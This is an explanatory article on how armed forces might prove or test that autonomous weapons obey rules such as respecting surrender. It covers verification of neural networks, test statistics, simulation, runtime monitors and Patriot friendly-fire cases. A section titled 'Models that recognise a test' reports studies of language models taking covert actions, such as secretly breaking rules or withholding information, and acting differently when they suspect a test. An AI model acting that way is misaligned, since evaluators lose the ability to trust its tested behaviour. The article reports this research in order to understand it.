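| Three road-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | The label stays the same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
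| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance, about 13,000 weights per network | The turn advice meets stated rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |

A network's size alone no longer rules out a proof. The tool handled a network with 138 million weights but failed to prove anything about some networks a hundredth as large. Its success rates in these tests don't predict its success on other networks, partly because the organisers of several tests removed the easy cases. The road-sign results show why such checks are useful. Two of the three networks labelled more than 95 per cent of ordinary German test images correctly, yet for 36 of the 45 properties the tool found a slightly altered image that received a different label.

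Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this may make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues tested classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. One network, trained for changes of up to 2 steps on a brightness scale of 255, labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the images, the tool could prove that the label was correct and that such changes would not alter it. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

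A proof may cover only tiny changes. In a competition test about a camera moving in a room, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but these cover movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A gust of wind moves a drone much further. The verification software can also be wrong. The organisers recorded incorrect or unsupported answers from eight of the 13 tools, though only one such answer from the winner.

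A more basic difficulty is what to prove. Local robustness takes the label of the starting image as given. If a network labels an ambulance "military truck", a successful proof shows that small changes won't make it stop. For a weapon, engineers would want something like this:

*for every image x: x shows a civilian → label(x) = civilian*

The right-hand side is a calculation on pixel values, but the left-hand side needs a formula that picks out exactly the images that show civilians, and no such formula is known. If engineers had one, they could use it in place of the network. Instead, they can only collect examples that people have labelled, and the proofs then cover images whose pixel values are close to those of the examples.

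*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the same difficulty for civilian machines. It finds that existing languages can't adequately specify correct perception, and that even "avoid collisions with pedestrians" is hard to define. It suggests specifying systems that work with some probability, "at least on datasets with similar distribution" to the training data. "Civilian" is harder to specify than "pedestrian" because a fighter without a uniform and a shopkeeper can look the same in an image.

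### Where recognition works better

ACAS Xu avoids much of this difficulty because its five inputs describe the position and motion of aircraft. Engineers can state a rule about those quantities for a whole range of physical situations, and the tool can prove that the rule holds or find a violation. Guns that defend ships have the same advantage, since speed alone distinguishes a missile approaching at 600 metres a second from an airliner flying at less than half that speed. The open sea also has few other objects to confuse with a missile. A narrow target class and a nearly empty background improve both the classifier's error rates and the share of real targets among the objects it flags. Radar-guided systems have still made fatal mistakes, as when US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

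Combining sensors can help even in harder places. Suppose the drone over the town has two classifiers that use different sensors, each with the error rates given earlier, and flags a person only when both identify a combatant. If their errors are independent, they flag about 181 of the 200 combatants and 25 of the 9,800 civilians. The share of flagged people who are combatants rises from 28 to 88 per cent. If both classifiers misidentify the same civilians, the share can stay as low as 28 per cent. For surrender, designers would instead have the drone hold fire when either sensor detects it.

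Several results support using more than one kind of sensor. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* cites work in which combining sensors improved detection in weather that was absent from the training data. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) presents 3,726 samples that combine infrared images with two other types, and treats metal and plastic tanks as separate classes, a distinction a detector would need to make to ignore a plastic decoy.

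Thermal imaging has also done well where colour cameras fail. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* cites an earlier rescue system that merged thermal images taken along a flight path, which makes the leaves in front of a person less visible. It found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert. The drone covered roughly six hectares of forest at about one metre a second, but a weapon could rarely fly that slowly over defended ground.

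## How many tests would show that violations are rare enough?

Engineers can't prove that a robot will always recognise a surrender, but they can put the whole robot through staged encounters and count how often it breaks the rule. If it never does, they can put an upper limit on how common violations are, but only under assumptions that are likely to be false in a war.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot wrongly fires in a fraction p of the encounters in which someone surrenders. If no test affects the outcome of another, the chance of getting through n tests without a violation is:

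*chance of n clean tests = (1 − p)ⁿ*

A robot that shoots one surrendering person in 100 gets through ten tests cleanly about 90 per cent of the time, so ten clean tests reveal little. It gets through 299 less than 5 per cent of the time. After 299 clean tests, engineers can therefore reject a violation rate of 1 in 100 or worse with 95 per cent confidence. The general limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have had a 5 per cent chance:

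*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The 3 is a rounded value of 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Violation rate to rule out | Tests needed with no violation | Tests needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

A robot whose true violation rate is exactly at the limit still has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If its developers can retest it after each failure without changing anything that matters, it has about a 23 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. An evaluator therefore needs to know about every run, including failures. The test can also reject good robots. A robot that errs once in 10,000 encounters is ten times better than a standard of 1 in 1,000, but it has about a one in four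 chance of committing at least one violation in 2,995 tests.

Only encounters in which the rule applies count as tests. A month of flights over empty desert provides no evidence about whether a robot respects surrender. If someone surrenders in one engagement out of 200, an army would need about 600,000 ordinary engagements to collect 2,995 with a surrender, so testers have to stage surrenders.

### What happened with aircraft and cars

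Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA used similar reasoning in 1993 to argue that testing cannot measure the reliability of software on which lives depend, such as flight controls. The usual target for such systems in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. They also rejected the popular shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates together, because such programs can fail on the same inputs.

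In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated this for driverless cars. American roads saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that driverless cars did no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

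Companies have since logged many miles by carrying passengers. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless-taxi company Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with figures for human drivers in the same areas. They found that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. That mileage is only a fifth of RAND's figure, but serious injuries are more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles.

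The study relied on crash records for human drivers, and Waymo had first tested its cars with a person at the wheel who could take over. Weapon developers can also run trials with a person ready to take over, but they have no comparable records of how often soldiers shoot people who are surrendering.

### How war breaks the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they match the conditions of use, and that the robot stays the same.

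Suppose testers stage 3,000 surrenders over 30 days, 100 a day, on the same range with the same volunteers. If the light determines the result, all 100 tests on a given day succeed or fail together, and the 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 30 independent tests. The upper limit on the violation rate rises from 0.1 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. Real test programmes will usually fall between these extremes. Errors cluster in war too, because a bank of smoke or a new pattern of uniform can affect every robot in a sector at once.

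Test results can be just as misleading if conditions in testing differ from those in use. Suppose a robot shoots one surrendering person in 10,000 by day and one in 50 at dusk, and testers stage only 1 per cent of the encounters at dusk. The average rate in testing is then about 3 in 10,000, and the robot has a 41 per cent chance of completing 2,995 tests without a violation. If half of the surrenders in the war happen at dusk, it will shoot about one in 100 of the people who surrender.

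Testers could repeat the whole programme for every combination of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as dusk, rain and smoke, make 1,024 combinations, and covering them all would take more than three million tests. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) names dozens of factors to do with weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and the enemy, and estimates that the possible conditions and scenarios could easily number in the billions or trillions.

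Even three million tests would not account for an enemy who chooses which situations the robot faces. The limit of 3/n applies to the average violation rate when situations occur at their usual frequency, but an opponent who finds a rare failure can provoke it repeatedly.

The robot's own side also changes the conditions. Arkin's simulated drone dropped a GBU-12 on a convoy, but that bomb was originally used against static targets such as buildings. According to the Department of Defense, its operators later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. Armies will probably find new uses for autonomous weapons too. But according to the guidebook, testers will probably have to show that each new use works, because these weapons have no operator in continuous control.

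### Test methods for autonomous weapons

In April 2025 the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a guidebook on lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice wrote it, and they make recommendations for development and for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which the military calls TEVV. They emphasise both whether the weapon is trustworthy and whether its operators trust it, which are easy to confuse.

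The guidebook belongs to a programme on "calibrated trust", which means that operators rely on a weapon only as far as its performance justifies. For that programme, an Army laboratory measured trust among more than 80 soldiers in table-top exercises, mock combat, simulations and engineering events. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* reports that the researchers also created a survey specifically for AI weapons. Such a survey can show that soldiers trust a weapon too much and may therefore launch it in conditions where nobody has tested it. It can't measure how often the weapon makes mistakes.

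The Department of Defense's own guidebook, published five months later, covers many test methods, including design of experiments, which means choosing tests so that each one yields as much information as possible. With ten yes-or-no conditions, for example, six well-chosen tests can include every combination of any two conditions: both present, both absent, or either one alone. If the robot fails whenever dusk and smoke coincide, one of the six tests will reveal it. The six tests may still miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions coincide.

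Other methods look for failures directly. In adversarial testing, a team tries to fool or disrupt the system, while automated searches look for unusual results and the limits of what the system can handle. Both find faults efficiently, but the rule of three does not apply to their results. Testers choose these cases for their difficulty, so the share that the robot fails is not its failure rate in use. If testers find no failures, they may simply have searched poorly.

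The guidebook also recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which lets testers see the system's internal decisions. Without it, they can miss that a robot passed a test for the wrong reason. If the robot doesn't shoot a surrendering man because its camera has frozen, a tester who sees only that it didn't fire will count the test as a success.

Bayesian statistics, another method in the guidebook, let a team count earlier evidence towards the total. If the team treats that evidence as equal to 2,000 clean tests, it needs only 995 more to support a violation rate below 1 in 1,000. But the team has to judge how much weight the earlier evidence deserves, and if it gives too much, it will claim a lower rate than the evidence supports.

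### What simulation adds

A simulator can stage more surrenders in a night than an army could stage in years, including some that would be too dangerous with real people. The Department of Defense advises running the robot's actual software in the simulation when practical. The rule of three then applies to the simulated world, where a million clean runs would put the violation rate below about 3 in a million. The step to the real world needs another term:

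*real violation rate ≤ simulated violation rate + rate at which simulation and reality disagree*

Only physical tests can measure how often the robot decides differently in reality than in simulation. Suppose engineers repeat 300 of the simulated encounters on a test range, and the robot makes the same decision each time. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the rate of disagreement. Every disagreement could be a violation, so the upper bound on the real rate of violations is also about 1 per cent, and another million simulations would barely change it. This bound holds only if the 300 tests resemble the encounters the robot would face in war.

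Simulation lets testers run rare situations more often than they occur in real use and correct for the difference afterwards. They might stage half of their runs at dusk and the rest in daylight, and find violations in 2 per cent of the dusk runs and none of the daylight ones. The overall violation rate would then be 2 in 10,000 if 1 per cent of real encounters happen at dusk, but 1 in 100 if half of them do. Testers cannot learn that share from the simulator, because it depends on where and when commanders use the weapon and on what the enemy does.

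People are especially hard to simulate. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot that hands table legs to a person and should let go only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are right. Researchers checked it with several techniques, including formal verification and simulation, and could observe people performing the task in a laboratory. Volunteers acting out a surrender can't reproduce how exhausted or wounded soldiers behave when they think a machine is about to kill them. Videos from Ukraine show soldiers surrendering to drones, but armies choose which ones to publish.

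Simulated tests can also be slow, because some decision software works properly only in real time and speeding up the simulation can make it less realistic. At ten minutes each, 2,995 encounters run in real time would take one simulator about three weeks, though an army could run many simulators in parallel.

The Department of Defense says simulation should complement live testing, not replace it. It recommends statistically comparing both the averages and the variability of simulated and live results. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, adds that test plans should specify when and how much testers will use simulation, and how they will validate it. Deciding this beforehand makes it harder for testers to trust the simulator only when they like its results.

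### Updates and learning after deployment

A run of 2,995 tests without a violation is evidence about one version of the robot, and military software now changes quickly. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* describes weapon systems that armed forces can reprogram in hours, days or weeks, and gives the example of the US Navy updating its Aegis combat software at sea in 2024. A test range that stages 50 surrenders a day would need 60 days to repeat the 2,995 tests. If updates arrive every week, each version gets only 350 tests, and the upper limit on the violation rate never falls below about 0.9 per cent.

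Engineers can keep some of their earlier evidence after each update. A change to the radio software, for example, shouldn't affect how the robot recognises surrender. This is easier to argue if critical code is isolated from the rest, as the Department of Defense recommends. Retraining the neural network can change every weight, so earlier evidence may no longer apply. When Stein and colleagues retrained their detector on artificial camouflage, its overall score rose, but it did worse on one type.

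Test results for a weapon that keeps learning in the field are only a "snapshot", because the weapon changes without being retested. The Department of Defense, which says such systems are not yet widespread, gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable, but it could affect how the vehicle behaves on any brown terrain.

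The guidebook also warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces most of what the system learned in its original training. The risk is greatest for important but rare situations, such as surrender, because everyday use gives the system no practice in them. A drone that spent months learning to recognise vehicles better could gradually lose its ability to recognise a man with his hands up, and nobody would notice until someone tried to surrender to it.

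*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) cites an earlier study, the *Summer Study on Autonomy*, which found conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". US policy requires new testing after a system changes by learning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. For a weapon that changes during a mission, that would mean stopping the mission. Designers can avoid this by freezing the network's weights before deployment, but the weapon then can't adapt when the enemy changes tactics.

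### Models that recognise a test

Plenty of advice exists on testing the AI systems that armed forces want to use in command and targeting. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO. General benchmark scores are not much help, however. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that nobody can show that a defence system is safe without requirements specific to its use, which a benchmark made of arbitrary tasks doesn't provide.

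Large language models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Special training reduced these actions from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent of cases in OpenAI's o3 model. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

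Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest in the *WARBENCH* test of legal compliance. When Anthropic released the model in February 2026, it reported in its safety report that Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment. Because the model had so often remarked that it was being tested, Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

None of this work involved weapons, and it doesn't establish that a targeting model would behave this way. But if a model broke a rule only when it detected no sign of a test, the 3/n limit would describe only its behaviour under test, however many more tests of the same kind were run.

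### Is it enough to do better than soldiers?

All these calculations take the acceptable rate as given. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, such robots would shoot about ten of every 10,000 people who surrendered to them.

Arkin argues that robots only have to obey the law of war better than human soldiers do, not perfectly. He thinks this is achievable because a robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself and has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement. As evidence of how soldiers behave, he cites a 2006 survey in which the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq.

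About 10 per cent of those surveyed reported mistreating non-combatants, for example by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property when it wasn't necessary. About 17 per cent agreed with treating all non-combatants as insurgents. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Forty-five per cent of the soldiers and 60 per cent of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

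These figures are disturbing, but none of them is a rate of violations per encounter, which is what a robot's tests would measure. Most of them measure attitudes, and someone who says he wouldn't report a comrade may never have seen a crime. The 10 per cent figure does concern conduct, but it counts soldiers rather than encounters. If each soldier had dealt with 1,000 civilians, and one soldier in ten had mistreated a single civilian, the rate would be 1 in 10,000 encounters. The true rate could be much higher, because soldiers may have mistreated several people or kept quiet about it. The survey also included acts a drone can't commit, such as kicking, and did not measure how often soldiers shot people who were surrendering.

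The survey does support a narrower part of Arkin's case. Angry soldiers and marines were more likely to report mistreating people, and those who had seen heavy combat were about twice as likely to report it. A machine would not have these motives, but the people who set its rules and thresholds might.

Comparing robots with soldiers requires knowing how often soldiers break the rule in the same kinds of encounter, with the same visibility, time pressure and danger. No such baseline exists, so nobody can calculate how many tests the comparison needs. If soldiers wrongly shoot one in every 100 people who surrender, 299 tests without a violation would support the claim that the robot does better. If they shoot one in 10,000, it would take 29,956.

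An average also doesn't show how errors are distributed. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of shooting someone who surrenders to them. The expected number of deaths is one, and the chance of at least one death is about 63 per cent. If 1,000 robots instead share software that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to recognise the enemy's white flags, the expected number is still one, but there is a 99.9 per cent chance of no deaths and a 0.1 per cent chance of 1,000. Commanders could stop the robots after the first few deaths if somebody noticed them. Shared software is also easier to correct, because one update can fix every robot, while retraining an army takes years. Human errors aren't fully independent either, because an illegal order or a brutal unit can lead many soldiers to commit the same crime.

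### What a demand for perfection would cost

Supporters of Arkin's position can reply that waiting for near-certainty also costs lives. Suppose soldiers wrongly shoot one surrendering person in 100 and a robot shoots one in 1,000. Among 10,000 people who surrender, the soldiers would kill 100 and the robots ten. If those people surrendered while an army waited for tests to support a rate of 1 in 10,000, its soldiers would kill 90 more of them than the robots would have.

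The reply is even stronger when the alternative is a weapon such as an artillery shell, which can't recognise a surrender at all. A munition that turned away from even half of the people surrendering in its path would be an improvement. Requiring it to match a careful infantryman before it could be used would make the war worse for the people it could spare.

The argument is sound if its numbers are right, but they are assumptions. The robot's rate has to come from tests that represent the war, and the human rate from records that armies don't have. Total harm also depends on how often an army attacks. If robots make attacks ten times as frequent because no soldier has to risk his life, a violation rate ten times lower doesn't reduce total harm. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* takes a position between the two sides, arguing that a state may invest in AI weapons to protect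 its population but must test them rigorously before deploying them.

Armies could gather some of the missing evidence by running the software in real operations without letting it fire. Soldiers would make the decisions while the software recorded what it would have done. Armies could then compare the software's choices with the soldiers' under realistic conditions. Investigators would still have to establish afterwards who had been surrendering. The enemy would also have had no reason yet to learn how to deceive the software, because only soldiers would have been deciding when to fire.

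## Can limits on use and human supervision make up for missing proof?

An army that can't prove that a robot obeys a rule, and can't test it enough, can still limit the damage. Commanders can confine the robot to places and targets where a mistake is unlikely to kill anyone the law protects. Engineers can add a simple device that stops the robot at a fixed limit, and a person can approve or cancel each attack. Armed forces already use all of these safeguards. The safeguards still need supporting evidence, because they depend on assumptions about conditions outside the robot's decision software, such as who is in the area or how closely an officer is paying attention.

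### Limits on place, time and target

A weapon's operating conditions are the places, times, targets and circumstances for which an army has tested and approved it. A limit such as "attack only inside this zone and before 06:00" is easy to check, but whether it protects anyone depends on who is in the zone.

Suppose a patrol confirms that a desert road is empty, and that civilian vehicles turn up at random, one every four hours on average. The chance that none has arrived after t hours is:

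*chance that the road is still empty = e^(−t/4)*

| Time since the patrol's check | Chance that no civilian vehicle has arrived |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 96% |
| 1 hour | 78% |
| 4 hours | 37% |
| 12 hours | 5% |

A drone that may attack only in the first ten minutes will rarely have to tell a bus from a troop carrier, while one that circles all night almost certainly will. These estimates assume that vehicles arrive independently, which can easily be false in war. If shelling starts in the next town, fifty cars may come down the road together.

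Limits on target type work best when few protected things resemble the target. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) describes a system that automates 95 per cent of the process of intercepting Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukraine. A Shahed has no crew who could surrender, and hitting the wrong drone usually just wastes the interceptor. The limit still fails if the software mistakes a crewed aircraft for a Shahed, so somebody has to keep such aircraft away or make sure the system can recognise them.

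### A simple monitor over a complex system

A runtime monitor runs separately from a system, checks it during use and stops it when it breaks a stated limit. Luckcuck recommends such monitors for components that engineers can't verify well, along with an architecture that keeps those components' failures from spreading to the rest of the robot. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a much simpler one takes over when the machine gets close to a dangerous state. Engineers then need to prove the safety property only for the simple controller and the switch between the two.

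Take a drone that must not leave its zone. The monitor has to act early enough for the drone to stop:

*stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)*

At 30 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 15 + 90 = 105 metres to stop. If its measured position can be wrong by up to 20 metres, the monitor has to intervene 125 metres before the boundary. Engineers can prove that this rule keeps the drone inside the zone at every speed it can reach, whatever its neural network commands, as long as the brakes and the error estimate are as good as they assumed.

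Jamming can make the error estimate unreliable. Without satellite navigation, a drone has to work out its position from its own movements, and small errors add up. If the error grows by one metre a second, it reaches 300 metres after five minutes, and the monitor has to intervene 405 metres before the boundary. A false satellite signal is worse, because the drone may report a precise position that is wrong. If the monitor uses the same receiver as the drone's navigation software, the false signal gives both the wrong position.

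A monitor also needs a safe action it can trigger. A ground robot can stop and lock its gun, but a missile in flight can only destroy itself or steer for an empty spot, if there is one. No device on an aircraft can recall a bomb after release.

The biggest restriction is that a simple monitor can enforce only rules that depend on simple checks, such as counting shots, reading a clock, checking a boundary or measuring the time since the last contact with an operator. To enforce the rule on surrender, it would need a classifier that recognises surrenders, and it would then no longer be simple or easy to verify.

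### Approving a shot and cancelling one

When a simple monitor can't check a rule, the usual answer is human supervision. Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist, has worked on and off since the late 1970s with Patriot, an air-defence missile system. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two ways for people to supervise it. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the attack, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it.

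The modes differ most when the operator does nothing, perhaps because he is distracted, unsure or cut off by jamming. A weapon that needs his approval then holds its fire, while one that he can only veto goes ahead with the attack.

In both modes, the benefit depends on how many mistakes the person catches:

*rate of wrong attacks = rate of wrong proposals × (1 − share the operator catches)*

If one proposal in 100 is wrong and the operator catches half of those, one proposal in 200 still leads to a wrong attack. Getting down to one in 1,000 would require catching nine mistakes out of ten. An army has to measure the share that operators catch by testing trained crews under realistic pressure, because including an approval button in the design doesn't establish it.

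Operators can catch serious errors when they have time and a reason to doubt the machine. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. He had several minutes to decide and knowledge that the warning system didn't use. Twenty years later, a Patriot crew in Kuwait had neither that much time nor comparable knowledge.

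### How a Tornado became an enemy missile

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent, at almost 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

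The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own signal. The computer identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the absence of a reply to a coded radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF). In simplified form, the classification was:

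*anti_radiation_missile(x) = profile_matches(x) and not friendly_reply(x)*

The profile was very broad because the programmers had based it on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not on those Iraq was known to have. A Tornado descending towards its own airfield fitted it. The battery queried the aircraft and got no answer, so both parts of the condition were met. A symbol on the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they fired in self-defence.

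The battery's crew followed their rules of engagement, and US Central Command's investigation reached the same conclusion, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A proof that the battery fired only at objects it had classified as hostile missiles would still have been valid that night, just as the proof about Arkin's governor would be valid for the attack on the funeral.

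On paper, several other safeguards stood between the Tornado and the missile.

| Safeguard | What the British inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF reply | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure |
| Unencrypted IFF reply, which all coalition aircraft used | Nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment |
| Cockpit warning of an IFF fault | Some power failures may not have triggered it |
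| Wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Return route | The published procedure ignored where the Patriots were and how far they could fire |
| Crew's judgement | They had about one minute, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system |

The safeguards were also less independent than they seemed. A power failure may have stopped both types of IFF reply, and the inquiry suspected that the missing communications equipment had made it harder to obtain the unencrypted codes.

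The crew couldn't see the aircraft itself. The Patriot's control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, so the crew were reviewing a classification without the evidence behind it. They could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a better picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

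Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft too, because its flight path was about to change and the computer would then have reclassified it. But a crew that waits when the missile is real may lose its radar and be killed. This crew's training had covered generic threats and had not concentrated on spotting false alarms, so they had little basis for deciding which risk was greater.

### One error in 20,500 flights, or two in eleven engagements

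The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, still judged Patriot's missile defence in the war "a substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

The board attributed the shootdowns partly to the amount of friendly air traffic. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. With about 60 batteries operating, Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. A system that flags combatants in a town where nearly everyone is a civilian has the same problem.

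Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. Hawley counts the same two losses against 11 engagements, so nearly one in five was against the wrong target. Both rates are correct, but a crew deciding whether to trust a missile symbol needs the second, even if a developer might prefer to quote the first. Tests could easily have missed the problem. If each sortie had an independent 1 in 20,500 chance of a friendly shootdown, a programme of 2,995 test flights would have about an 86 per cent chance of finishing without one.

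A tighter limit on targets might have prevented the loss of the Tornado. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when practically every aircraft over Iraq was American or British. He said that if the system couldn't tell a missile from an aeroplane, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor doesn't rely on the machine recognising anything, but pilots have to stay in it and battery crews have to know where it is.

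### A second look that fired the missile

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would take a second look before any launch. The control stations could stay in automatic mode, because the system couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Hawley reports that the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, whom CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of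 Navy Jet* identifies as Lieutenant Nathan White.

The new safeguard required people to do something like approve a launch rather than veto it, but the order that released the weapon sounded like an order to get ready. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A military investigation instead attributed the launch to operators at two batteries, according to a *Washington Post* report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In either case, human supervision didn't prevent a launch based on a false track.

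A model checker could have exposed part of this fault. The sequence "automatic mode, false track, launchers to ready, fire" is a short path through a few states, much like the sequence in which the drone fires after a soldier raises his hands. But someone would have had to model the operators' procedures as well as the software, and specify that setting the launchers to "ready" must never cause them to fire.

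Hawley also criticizes the Army more broadly for adopting a mode designed for a different job. An engineer told him that Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement short of stopping it. An Army general later asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

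### How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested it in two experiments with more than 500 people, using a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each with a symbol that marked it as an ally or an enemy. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which it was, heard a robot's opinion, and then decided whether to fire.

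The robot's advice was random. When it differed from participants' answers, they still reversed those answers in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the advice to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. The researchers had made the task hard on purpose, so it is natural that people looked for help. But a supervisor who changes a correct answer because a machine's answer differs adds errors instead of removing them.

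Trained professionals make similar mistakes. For *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator and showed them a false message about an engine fire, while other instruments showed a normal engine. All the pilots who saw the message shut the engine down, and most later remembered another sign of fire that had never appeared. Across the study, pilots who felt more accountable for their performance made fewer such errors.

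An aid can also stop people noticing what it misses. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Those with no aid responded to 97 per cent of a set of important events. Those with a usually reliable aid that failed to announce these events responded to only 59 per cent, even though the gauges showed the same information. A robot's supervisor who waits for the software to report a surrender could miss one that is visible on the screen.

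Experience with AI may reduce automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew very little about AI tended to distrust it. Those with slightly more knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew more.

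None of these experiments tested soldiers in combat, so they can't show what share of mistakes a weapons crew would catch. But they make it unreasonable to assume that a crew would catch nearly all of them. An army could measure the share by inserting false tracks into exercises and counting how many the crew rejects.

### Attacks without a link in Ukraine

Reports from Ukraine in 2026 describe weapons that no supervisor could have stopped. The evidence for what happened is much stronger than the evidence for how the weapons chose their targets.

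On 10 June *New Scientist* published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who had spoken at the Ukrainian embassy in London. He described a test about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, a unit launched ten quadcopters, which flew 3 to 5 kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. There was no communications link and no video.

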